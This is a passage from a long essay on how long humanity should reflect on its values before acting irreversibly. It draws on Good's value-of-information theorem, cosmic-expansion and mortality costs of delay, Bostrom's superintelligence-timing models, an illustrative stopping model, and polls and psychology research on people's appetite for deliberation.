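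This is a convincing reply to anyone who takes today's agreement as a sign that people are close to the views they would reach on reflection. But the random walk is too pessimistic a model of some kinds of reflection. When people correct the same factual mistake, their views usually move closer together, as the parties' views did in Dallas after reading the same briefing. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that much disagreement has such causes. People who reflect together may converge at first, while they are correcting mistakes, and drift apart later, when they reach questions that the facts don't settle. If so, a society that reflected in order to agree would do best to stop earlier than a person reflecting for her own sake.

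The woman does not need her neighbours to agree with her. She has more reason to worry if her own values are under-defined, because more years of reflection might then keep changing her views without making her any better by her own standards.

A society that can't agree may not need to reflect for longer either. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a deal in which people with ordinary values turn the Milky Way into the kind of utopia they like, while those who want as much happiness as possible take all the other galaxies humanity can reach. Each side gets nearly everything it wants without having to persuade the other. They warn that threats could ruin such deals, and that deals work badly between groups that both want as many resources as possible.

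### Reflection in three weeks

The slow pace of human thought may not be a permanent limit. In a footnote to his 2024 reading list, Aldred mentioned recent discussions that took seriously the idea that the long reflection could last "just weeks". The participants thought that very fast AI systems would probably do most of the thinking, which would make clock time a poor measure of how much reflection had occurred. These discussions were not public, so outsiders can't examine the reasons behind the figure. Ord wants reflection to come before superintelligence, so the reflection he proposes could not use the most powerful of these systems.

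MacAskill once imagined ten billion people reflecting for 10,000 years. A trillion AI systems could do the same amount of thinking in three weeks if each ran at about 1,700 times human speed, but each would get through only a century of thought. If later ideas depend on earlier ones, so that the 10,000 years must be consecutive, each system would need to run at about 170,000 times human speed to finish in three weeks.

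AI has already shortened some very long inquiries. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, October 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). Anyone who said in 2020 that such problems needed another century of human thought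 was mistaken, and the same prediction about ethics could also be wrong.

A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is correct, but it has no comparable way to check an answer in ethics. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. Questions about what to value are among the most open-ended. If there is no moral truth, the only test of an answer is whether the person would endorse it, and she can apply that test only at her own speed.

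AI could still do a great deal. It could find out whether fish feel pain, point out that two of the woman's principles conflict, or collect the experiences of a million parents. People can check much of that work, and it might take up most of the time in an ordinary reflection. AI could also try to predict what she would come to value. She could test its predictions for the coming week by waiting. But she could never test a prediction about her views after 10,000 years of thought, and accurate predictions over a week would be weak evidence for it.

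Faster thinking by today's people would not replace the contribution of new people either. If much of a society's moral change comes from people who grew up differently, a simulation would have to include new people too, with their own childhoods and disagreements. It might run through a hundred generations in an afternoon, and the father who was glad about his daughter's values might feel less sure about the values of so many simulated strangers.

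### Being told an answer and coming to hold it

If there were a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician could use the result without reading the proof or understanding why it is true. It is harder to adopt values without understanding the reasons for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask the reader to imagine buying a birthday present for a partner. You might strongly suspect that after countless years of ethical thought you would spend the money differently, because you would have found no way to justify giving your partner's interests special weight. Few people would cancel the present for that reason, and if there is no moral truth, it isn't clear that buying it would be a mistake.

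Suppose that after three weeks an AI tells the woman that, with 10,000 years to think, she would decide against having a child. She could follow this as she would a doctor's advice, because she trusts the source. If all she wanted was a sound decision and she had good reason for that trust, she would have no need to reflect further. But if she wanted to become wiser, following the advice would leave her no wiser, and she would have to live by a conclusion she didn't understand.

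She could ask for the reasons, and the deliberative polls give some idea of how they might affect her. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier polls, which separated the effect of information from the effect of discussion, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. The participants in Dallas, who discussed the issues for a weekend, changed their opinions a lot and then mostly changed back. So a summary of 10,000 years of thought seems unlikely to give anyone new values by itself.

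A good AI adviser would do better than a booklet. It could answer every objection the woman raised, arrange for her to spend time with families, and return to the subject for as long as she liked. But this would take months or years, and a very persuasive adviser might persuade her of almost anything, in which case she could learn little about her own values from the fact that she agreed. Consulting a second adviser might not resolve this. Forethought expects people to choose advisers with different training and personalities, and thinks this is one reason people who begin with similar values could end up far apart. To guard against mere persuasion, she would want to leave the conversation for a while and see whether she still held the new view among her friends and at work. Faster computers would not shorten that test. In Dallas, people spent ten months back in ordinary life after forming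 their new views, and most of the changes did not last.

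## What delay costs, and how to calculate when to stop

If the woman spends a year checking whether she still agrees with her adviser, she has one year less to have a child. If thinking took no time and she kept the same options, she would seem to have no reason ever to stop. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved something close to this in "On the Principle of Total Evidence".

### Free information

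Good considered a person who picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. He proved that she never expects to do worse by looking at free information before she chooses, and that she expects to do better if the information might change her choice.

Suppose the woman thinks she has an even chance of enjoying motherhood. Having a child is worth 10 to her if she would enjoy it and −6 if she wouldn't, and staying childless is worth 0. If she chooses now, she will have the child, because the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2, which is more than 0. If a free test could tell her beforehand whether she would enjoy it, she would have the child only after a good result, and her expected value would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The test is therefore worth 5 − 2 = 3 to her.

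The general proof compares two totals. A person who chooses now gets

max over acts of [Σ P(result) × value of the act given that result]

and a person who learns the result first gets

Σ P(result) × [max over acts of the value of the act given that result]

The first person has to pick one act to cover every result. The second can pick the best act for each result, so her total can't be lower.

Others had seen this before Good. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s but never published it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) draws attention to a neglected version that Hosiasson published in 1931.

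Skyrms also extends the theorem to a person who gathers no evidence and only thinks. Working out a consequence of what she already knows can change her beliefs just as an observation can, because real people aren't certain of everything that follows from what they know. This idea comes from Ian Hacking, and Pettigrew (2024) builds on it in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. It is a problem for Sommavilla's claim that a woman who has found good reason to act has no reason to deliberate again. If she would lose nothing by thinking more and it might change her mind, Good's theorem gives her a reason to do so.

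Thinking usually takes time or other resources, and a test worth 3 is not worth buying for 4. Pettigrew treats the decision to keep inquiring like any other decision. A detective who already knows that the suspect was at the scene could keep checking, but each check adds less certainty, and at some point she would do better to look for a motive. In another of his examples, a glazier counting the windows of the Chrysler Building for a lucrative bid should stop when she overhears a stranger describing the symptoms of a stroke. On Good's assumptions, people should stop thinking only when its benefit is smaller than what they give up for it, and it has no benefit once no discovery could change what they do.

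### Thinking that changes what a person wants

Reflection on values may break those assumptions. Skyrms points out that one of them is that the person is certain she will respond rationally to what she learns. He imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the evidence shows. The prisoner would be better off without the evidence. Gathering information must also leave the choice itself unchanged. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry, which uses up the match.

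*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a philosophy blog post, adds the case of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A free plot summary would reveal the villain and spoil the novel, which she would otherwise have enjoyed more. The post also states an assumption that matters more here, that the person's basic desires don't change.

Good's totals use a single set of values, but people who reflect on their values may end up with different ones. Suppose the woman now values having a child at 2 and staying childless at 0. Ignoring the time it takes, a year of philosophy would give her an even chance of coming to love solitude and deciding against a child. By her present values, the year has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, while choosing today to have a child is worth 2. But if she did come to love solitude, she would be glad she had waited.

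A realist can treat the new love of solitude as a possible discovery, so it counts as more information and the theorem applies. An anti-realist has to ask what the woman wants to happen if her values change. Skyrms's extension of the theorem to pure thinking requires her to have a kind of trust in her later beliefs. On the supposition that she will end up 80% sure of something, she must now be 80% sure of it. The counterpart for values would be a meta-preference. On the supposition that reflection will lead her to love solitude, she must now want to live by that love.

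People trust some changes of mind in this way but not others. The commenter under Dai's essay who compared reflection to factorising a number also imagines a hypnotist who tells a person in a trance that the factors are 2 and 2. The person wakes up grateful. Hardly anyone would agree in advance to believe whatever the hypnotist told them, and most people would pay to avoid him. But most would welcome a change of values that came from learning a fact or noticing that two of their wishes conflict.

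Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad* shows that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, on the plausible existing theories of how such people should choose. A woman whose values are so under-defined that she can't say even roughly how much solitude matters to her compared with family may be such a person, and could then reasonably turn down free information. So even when people lose nothing by delaying, an anti-realist can't assume that more reflection is always worth having. Where people do trust the process, though, the case for stopping has to come from what they lose by delaying.

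### Galaxies that drift out of reach

The largest estimates of what delay would lose come from astronomy. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the energy of other stars goes unused while humanity stays on Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has around 10¹³ stars. He calculated that if ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

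Bostrom argued that even someone who wants as many happy lives as possible should want humanity to be careful rather than hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose only a small part of what they offer. He thought such a person should accept that delay if it cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point.

The expansion of space is accelerating, and it carries distant galaxies beyond the reach of anything that leaves Earth, even light. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the volume of space humanity could affect falls by about one part in five billion each year, the same figure he gives in *The Precipice*. That amounts to three galaxies a year. A delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%.

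Ord therefore thinks a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what humanity does in each remaining galaxy by more than one part in five billion. He assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. If that model is wrong, someone will have to recalculate the loss.

Cosmic expansion makes delay worse only for people who care about distant galaxies. The last of those will move out of reach in about 150 billion years, but gravity binds the Milky Way to about 54 neighbouring galaxies, which will stay within reach long after that.

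Ord's rate also measures only the loss from postponing space settlement. He proposes postponing superintelligence too, and people would suffer losses from that delay much sooner.

### People now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist, and asks when they should want superintelligence. He supposes that it could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so that everyone died at the rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is 0.05 to 0.08% a year. They could then expect to live for about 1,400 more years, where they now have about 40. If launching it carried a probability x of killing everyone at once, a launch today would still raise life expectancy as long as

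(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. A patient who accepts the operation may still put it off in the hope of finding a better surgeon. In his simplest model with a choice of dates, the risk of disaster starts at p and falls at a continuous yearly rate s as safety research advances. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The best launch date is

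t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or today, if the formula gives a negative number. Take a starting risk of 50%. If researchers can cut the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years. If they can halve it each year, the best delay is about four, because the work is soon done. If they can cut it by only 1% a year, people should launch at once, since more of them would die waiting than the research would save.

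Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3% a year, which lengthens the delays in this model because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a launch might bring. A better quality of life after the launch shortens the delays. When he allows safety research to speed up once there is a finished system to study, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it. These models are about safety, but a person waiting for wiser values rather than safer machines faces the same kind of trade-off.

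The short delays depend heavily on one simplification. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. The actual rate is only about 0.75% (62 million deaths a year among a little over eight billion people), because most people die old and most people aren't old yet. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, his rate gives a best delay of about eight months, while the actual rate gives about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

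People also want things other than to live as long as possible. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain most from an early launch, but he notes that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a later one. In *Full speed ahead*, a newsletter essay attacking *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a 58-year-old writer finds the case for rushing abhorrent, partly from fear that AI will kill people before the writer turns 65. One participant in the paper's forum discussion grants that counting only existing people's interests may not be the right view overall, but defends it as one part of a more complex view.

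However, a person who wants to see the benefits herself must value later ones less, because she may die before they arrive. If she has a 2% chance of dying in the next year, a benefit that arrives a year late is worth at least 2% less to her. Her risk of death sets a minimum discount rate, and any impatience is added to that. The minimum doesn't apply to what she wants for her grandchildren or for strangers in the year 5000.

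### A model of when to stop

The costs of delay can all go into one calculation. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that humanity is considering an irreversible act that would be worth 1 if people did it now and 2 if they did it after complete reflection. About half of the possible gain arrives in the first 14 years. Each year of delay shrinks the value of the whole outcome at a rate r, which combines impatience, mortality, lost galaxies and the chance of a catastrophe that acting would have prevented. If people reflect for T years and gain G(T), the outcome is worth

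V(T) = e^(−rT) × (1 + G(T))

They should stop when another year of thought would improve the outcome by the same percentage as another year of delay would take away:

G′(T) / (1 + G(T)) = r

The answer depends on how the gains arrive. On curve A, people get roughly 5% of whatever remains to be gained each year:

G(T) = 1 − e^(−0.05T)

On curve B, the gains tail off more slowly:

G(T) = T / (T + 14)

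After 20 years, people have 63% of the gain on curve A and 59% on curve B. After a century, they have 99% and 88%.

For curve A, the stopping condition becomes 0.05e^(−0.05T) = r(2 − e^(−0.05T)), so

T = 20 × ln[(0.05 + r) / 2r]

For curve B, it becomes 14 = r(2T + 14)(T + 14), so

T = [√(196 + 112/r) − 42] / 4

| Value lost per year of delay (r) | Best length on curve A | Best length on curve B |
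|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 22 years | 16 years |
| 0.1% | 65 years | 73 years |
| One part in five billion | 370 years | 187,000 years |

People who lose 3% of the value each year should stop after five or six years on either curve. They don't need to calculate this precisely, because on curve A stopping three years too early or too late would lose them only about 1% of the value. This makes the regress of deliberating about how long to deliberate less of a problem. People whose annual loss, r, is above about 7% should act at once on both curves.

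Higher stakes add little to how long impatient people should reflect. At a 3% discount rate, if complete reflection would make the outcome a million times better instead of twice as good, the best length rises only to about 20 years on curve A and 16 on curve B, because delay shrinks a huge gain by the same percentage as a small one. Even if acting today would do harm, and so be worth −1, the best length is only 28 years on curve A and 25 on curve B. So even if the whole future is at stake, that alone can't justify thousands of years of reflection to someone who discounts the future at 3%.

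A long life doesn't justify long delays either, if people want to see the results for themselves. If we count only mortality, at Bostrom's 2.5% yearly risk of death, the best length is eight years on curve A and seven on curve B. If medicine gave everyone a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the best lengths would be 71 and 89 years. A healthy woman of 22 already has about as low a yearly risk of death as that life expectancy implies, but her risk will rise as she gets older, so she has reason to stop sooner.

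Faster thinking affects how much people gain more than how long they should wait. If AI sped up the gains on curve A tenfold, the best length of reflection at 3% would fall only from about six years to a little over four, but people would by then have 89% of the possible gain instead of 25%.

The gain should include only improvements that people can't make after they act. Suppose they could still make nine-tenths of the improvement after acting, so that acting now would be worth 1.9. On curve A, they should then act at once unless r is below about 0.26%. This is the model's version of the case for growing without a waiting period.

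If the discount rate r is constant, people who redo the calculation halfway through will get the same stopping date. But real people may not discount at a constant rate. Bostrom mentions a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant rate would have to be something like 50% a minute to explain that behaviour. A society that felt the same way about an irreversible act could postpone it each time the date came round, and go on reflecting for much longer than it had ever wanted to.

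### What the first decades can't show

For very patient people, the best length depends heavily on the curve. At Ord's rate of loss, it is 370 years on curve A and 187,000 on curve B. On curve A, the remaining gain shrinks so quickly that dividing r by ten adds only about 46 years to the best length. On curve B, the remaining gain after T years is about 14/T for large T, so dividing r by 100 makes the best length roughly ten times as long.

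Even with a perfect measure of moral improvement, which nobody has, people would find it hard to tell which curve they were on by starting to reflect and watching how the gains came in. The two curves are never more than 14 percentage points apart, and they are within about five points of each other for the first 20 years. Much smaller differences can matter too. If 99% of the gain arrived as on curve A and 1% as on curve B, the resulting curve would never differ from curve A by more than about 0.14 of a percentage point. But at Ord's rate the best length would be about 19,000 years, compared with 370 for curve A alone.

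The gains might also grow without limit, for example if each tenfold extension of the period adds about the same amount. If they again reach half of the original value after 14 years, the best length is still about five years at 3%, but about 275 million years at Ord's rate.

The deliberative polls and long-running surveys cover periods from a weekend to a few decades. They can help someone who loses 3% a year by waiting, if she is willing to guess how changes of opinion translate into better values. They are almost no help to someone who loses one part in five billion a year, because her answer depends on what people would learn in the second or even the hundredth millennium of reflection.

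For her, stopping too early is the worse mistake. If she waits 187,000 years and the gains follow curve A, she loses about 0.004% of the value. If she stops after 370 years and the gains follow curve B, she loses nearly 2%. So a person who is really this patient, and thinks curve B has even a small chance of being right, should prefer a very long wait.

But it takes very little to make someone less patient than this. On curve B, 10,000 years is the best length only if the total yearly loss is no more than about one part in 14 million. On curve A, the rate would have to be too low for anyone ever to measure. A species that typically lasts a million years has a yearly extinction risk of roughly one in a million. If acting would remove that risk, the risk alone reduces the best length to about 200 years on curve A and 2,600 on curve B. This is why Ord's requirement that humanity make itself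 safe first is so important to the case for a long wait. A slight preference for sooner over later would have an even larger effect. Someone who cares 0.1% less about each successive year should stop within 75 years on either curve, and most of the discount rates researchers have measured in people are far higher than that.

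## How much deliberation people have shown they want

No published survey seems to ask people how long humanity should deliberate about its values before doing something it can't undo. Pollsters have asked about slowing or pausing a powerful technology, and a few researchers have asked whether society should settle moral questions by thinking for a long time. Psychologists and economists have measured how much people enjoy thinking, how badly they want answers and how long they will wait for money. All of this evidence is indirect; for example, someone who wants her own money now may still want humanity to deliberate for a long time.

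### Polls about delaying AI

One poll did specify a length of time. In spring 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing some large AI systems. YouGov (2023) described the letter to 20,810 American adults and asked whether they supported or opposed a six-month pause in some AI development. Of these adults, 69% supported it, 13% opposed it and 18% weren't sure.

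The question mentioned the leaders who wanted a pause but nobody who opposed one, which probably raised support. Respondents also couldn't choose a different length, so people who wanted to wait ten years would have answered yes along with people who would accept six months at most.

Other pollsters have asked about a pause that would last until a condition is met, rather than for a set time. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Such a pause could last two years or forever, and it would end once AI was proven safe, even if people had not yet worked out what they valued.

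Of the respondents, 61% thought that the transformation of human society and values was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. But 66% thought that creating abundance was a good reason to develop it, so at least a quarter must have given both answers. Nobody asked them how many years of abundance they would give up to avoid that transformation.

Support for a pause may partly be a first reaction. Bryson Gillette sorted respondents by how much they knew about what AI can already do. An immediate pause was the second most popular approach among those who knew least, but it wasn't in the top three among those who knew most, whose favourite was to regulate AI as governments regulate medicines. The better informed also worried more about the risks than other people did, however, so they weren't in a hurry.

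More recent polls found similar views. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans hold that view, while 8% think AI is developing too slowly. Gallup found that 80% would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% would put speed first. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. This fits Arel's expectation that most people, on reflection, would support slowing the dangerous uses of AI while speeding up others, such as health and education. But none of these results shows how long people think a period of moral reflection should last.

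Experts have given no clearer answer. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI professionals when we should build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the options as ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", which could mean ten years or a thousand. There was little agreement within or between the professions.

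A pollster could learn more by asking different groups about different lengths of reflection, from six months to a thousand years, and telling each group what it would miss in the meantime. If a thousand years were nearly as popular as ten, that would suggest people were endorsing caution and paying little attention to the number.

### Letting society think for a long time

In the closest thing to a survey about moral reflection, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe polled about 1,000 Americans, recruited online, in 2022. They described seven ways of making social policy when people disagree about morality, including democracy, debate between well-intentioned experts, and thinking for a long time. On average, respondents agreed that thinking for a long time would produce good policy.

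The researchers then asked respondents to imagine a future society in which everyone was well-meaning, well educated and smarter than the smartest people today. This raised approval of the methods overall, but approval of long thinking hardly changed. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe suggest that people see long thinking as a way to improve values no matter who does it. In the last version of the question, respondents had to suppose that the method would lead to the opposite of their own view on abortion. Approval fell, but on average people still approved of every method except relying on friends and family.

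This is evidence of a real meta-preference, because people endorsed a way of forming values even when they disliked the result. It is weak evidence of how strong that preference is, because agreeing with a survey question takes no effort and people tend to do it whatever the question. Most respondents also expected each method to lead to views a little closer to their own, and those who did tended to approve more. Respondents may have wanted society to think for a long time partly because they assumed it would come to agree with them.

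A follow-up survey by Hobbhahn and Landgrebe supports this suspicion. The wording of the answers made little difference, but approval fell when the people deciding had different moral or political views from the respondent. It fell a great deal when AIs replaced the wise humans of the future, even though the question described the AIs as benevolent.

That matters for the idea that AI could compress a long reflection into a few weeks, because people who want humans to do the deciding may have to accept a longer wait. However, a third survey, in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, found some openness to letting AI predict the results of human thought. One option was to instruct an AI assistant to do what its users would do if they had a very long time to think. Respondents generally preferred instructions that involved reflection to those that didn't, and letting the company decide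 was unpopular. People may be much more willing to take advice from an AI that predicts their future thinking than to be governed by one.

None of these surveys defined "a long time". Someone who usually makes up her mind over dinner might have pictured a month.

### Accepting an invitation to deliberate

Governments sometimes invite randomly chosen citizens to deliberate about a policy and recommend what to do. On average, between 3% and 10% of those invited respond, according to *Citizens assemblies and panels on the rise*, a blog post from Go Vocal, a company that sells software for public consultation. The commitment is modest, averaging 3.7 full days of meetings spread over six or seven weeks in the cases that the OECD collected.

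In 1989, the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed an assembly of perhaps a thousand citizens who would deliberate on one issue "for a year perhaps" (quoted in Spada and Peixoto 2025, *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*). The median assembly in the records Spada and Peixoto examined had 40 members. They count low acceptance rates among the main reasons to doubt that assemblies represent the public, since the few people who accept an invitation may differ from the rest of those invited.

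The more than 90% of people who don't accept the invitation may still want society to deliberate. A nurse who works weekends may throw the letter away and still be glad that somebody is going. Others may think that the letter is a scam or that ministers will ignore the result. The OECD reports evidence that people respond more readily when public decision-makers have committed to the process. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) studied whether the format and wording of the invitation affect willingness to take part, partly because many people distrust letters from the government. If a better letter would change someone's answer, her refusal is weak evidence of how much reflection she wants.

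Political scientists have disagreed about how reluctant people are to deliberate about politics. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that most Americans would rather not take part in politics. In their view, people want trustworthy officials to run the country out of sight, and get involved mainly because they suspect officials of serving themselves. In one of their surveys, 86% agreed that elected officials would help the country more if they stopped talking and took action.

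Michael Neblo and colleagues replied in "Who Wants to Deliberate, and Why?" (2010) that people who avoid politics as it is now might still want to deliberate if it were done better. They found that many more people were willing to deliberate than earlier research suggested. Younger people, poorer people and members of racial minorities, who take less part in ordinary politics, were especially willing. To test whether people would act on this interest, they also offered them a real chance to discuss immigration online with their own member of Congress.

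They repeated the statement that officials should stop talking, and added one that officials should debate thoroughly before making major changes. Many people agreed with both. The two are compatible, because a voter may believe that politicians bicker too much and think too little. But a pollster who asked about a long reflection could probably get a majority either for careful thought before any irreversible step or for an end to endless debate, depending on the wording.

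Even the keenest of these people volunteered for an hour or a few days. This is strong evidence that many people want some deliberation, but we can infer almost nothing from it about whether they would want centuries of it. Organisers set the length of an assembly by what they can afford and how long they think members will tolerate, so the 3.7 days don't show when the members themselves would have stopped.

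### Wanting an answer

Psychologists have measured the wish to stop deliberating more directly. Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster defined the need for closure as a desire for a firm answer to a question and a dislike of ambiguity. Their 1994 questionnaire asks people, for example, whether they would rather hear bad news than remain uncertain. Kruglanski and Webster (1996) later distinguished two tendencies in people with a strong need for closure, who "seize" on an early answer and then "freeze", holding on to it when new information arrives.

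The need for closure is partly a lasting trait, but it also varies with circumstances. In one experiment, Kruglanski, Webster and Klem had pairs of people discuss a legal case, some of them in a room with a noisy printer. The noise made participants harder to persuade if they had already formed an opinion and easier to persuade if they had not. Tiredness and time pressure also increase the need for closure, while expecting to justify a judgement to others tends to reduce it.

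The wish to stop deliberating can be a considered preference or a reaction to a passing irritation, such as a noisy printer. If a woman deciding whether to have a child has wanted to settle the matter for two years, on good days and bad, that wish should count for something. If she wants to settle it only late at night after a long shift, the wish probably comes from tiredness, and she has reason to sleep before deciding. A society choosing when to stop reflecting might feel similar pressure during a war or an election, and should then ask again when things are calmer.

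The need for cognition is a liking for effortful thought. The questionnaire that John Cacioppo and Richard Petty developed to measure it in the 1980s includes the statement "I find satisfaction in deliberating hard and for long hours." Enjoying such deliberation isn't necessarily a reason to postpone decisions for a long reflection, because a person could enjoy thinking just as much about chess, or about the consequences of a decision she has already made.

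Webster and Kruglanski found only a weak negative correlation between the two needs, so many people must score high on both or low on both. A detective may love a puzzle and be desperate to solve it. Someone else may find thinking tedious but be comfortable leaving a question open for the rest of her life. She wouldn't object to a long period of reflection, though she would contribute little to it.

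Scores on the two questionnaires don't translate naturally into years. A high score for closure suggests a shorter period of reflection than a low score, other things being equal, but we can't tell from the scores whether the difference is between two weeks and a month or between a decade and a millennium.

### Waiting for money and saving lives

Economists measure patience in units of time. For the Global Preferences Survey, Armin Falk and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Interviewers offered hypothetical choices between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months. The German version began with €100 today or about €154 later. Interviewers then raised or lowered the later sum, over five questions in all, to find roughly where each person would switch to waiting. They also asked people to rate their willingness to give up something today in order to benefit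 more in the future.

Average patience was generally higher in richer countries, and Sweden's was among the highest. But patience varied more within countries than between them, so a global average would hide most of the disagreement about how long to wait.

Many people who choose €100 today over €110 in a year aren't deeply impatient. They may owe rent or doubt that the later payment would arrive. Treating their choice as a discount rate for humanity's future would give a rate of at least 10% a year and imply that they want irreversible acts to go ahead at once. It would be strange to infer that from a choice about €100. The choice also concerns when the respondent herself gets paid, whereas most of the people a long reflection would affect haven't been born.

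Maureen Cropper and colleagues (1994) came closer to the right subject by surveying 3,000 American households about saving lives. Respondents chose between a programme that would save some lives now and one that would save more later. The median respondent considered saving one person today as good as saving six people in 25 years or 45 in 100 years. These answers imply a discount rate of about 7% a year over 25 years and just under 4% a year over 100 years.

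People can't have meant this as a general principle. At 3.8% a year, one life today would be worth about 10¹⁶⁵ lives in 10,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some respondents also chose as they did because they expected society to find other ways to save the later lives by then. Someone with that optimism about technology could value every generation equally.

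In "Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference", Shane Frederick (2003) showed that people's answers about present and future lives depend heavily on how the question is asked. He used several methods, and the results ranged from steep discounting of future lives to none. When he asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one in a hundred years, most judged the two equally bad.

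The two kinds of question ask people to do different things, so answers that show equal concern for all generations aren't necessarily the more considered ones. A person can judge two deaths equally bad and still choose to save the people she can save today. For a waiting period, the choice between programmes may be the better guide to what people would do, since someone now alive would have to give something up, while the comparison of deaths is the better guide to what they think would be fair.

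These studies are not a safe basis for choosing a discount rate for humanity. Someone's wishes would support a few years of waiting at a rate of 4% and an enormous number at zero, and Frederick could shift people's answers across most of that range by rephrasing the question.

### Predicting one's own changes

People who expect their values to stay the same have little reason to wait and see how those values develop. If that expectation is wrong, they may ask for too little reflection.

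Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued in "The End of History Illusion" (2013) that people underestimate how much they will change. They studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values and tastes had changed over the last ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. In one study, people were willing to pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay only $80 for a concert that week by the band they had loved ten years before.

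One weakness of the method is that people may exaggerate how much they have changed, perhaps because they like to think they have grown. Quoidbach and colleagues compared the reported changes in personality with a survey that had tested the same Americans twice, about ten years apart, and the amounts were similar. They had no such check for values.

The other weakness is statistical. Suppose a man rates the importance of tradition at 5 out of 10, and thinks he will rate it either 3 or 7 in ten years, with equal probability. If a researcher asks him to fill in the questionnaire as his future self, his best single answer is 5. The researcher would then record a prediction of no change, although the man is certain he will change and doesn't know in which direction.

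Asking people outright how likely they are to change avoids that problem. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe did this for moral questions such as abortion and eating meat, and over 80% of respondents thought it unlikely they would change their minds within ten years. But most also reported that they hadn't changed their minds in the previous ten, so they expected about as little change as they remembered. The panel studies of American adults suggest that they were roughly right. The illusion may be stronger for favourite bands than for moral opinions.

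However, all these people were predicting how much they would change in ordinary life. To know how much reflection she needs, the woman would have to predict how much she would change if she deliberately examined her values, with good advisers and plenty of time. The voters who spent a weekend in Dallas changed their answers considerably, and there is no reason to think they expected to. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe's respondents may be especially poor judges of how much they would change. Most of them believed they had thought about moral questions at least as deeply as the average person, so they may have felt they had little reflection left to do.

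If people greatly underestimate how much they will change, they have a good reason to keep their values open to revision, and a weaker reason to want a long period of deliberation first. Similarly, a man who underestimates how much his taste in music will change should avoid a tattoo of his favourite band, but he doesn't have to spend ten years thinking about music. This illusion can also affect the wish to reflect, since someone who is now eager for a thousand years of philosophy may be underestimating how soon she will want to do something else.

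### Impatience that a person disowns

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. Frankfurt called the second wish a second-order desire, the kind of meta-preference an anti-realist has to take seriously. Similarly, someone who hurries a decision and hates herself for hurrying is impatient, but she doesn't want her impatience to govern what she does.

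Some people will accept a restriction to protect themselves from their own impatience. In "Tying Odysseus to the Mast" (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported on a bank in the Philippines that offered 710 customers a savings account they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, but 28% opened it. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had risen by 81 percentage points more than in a control group.

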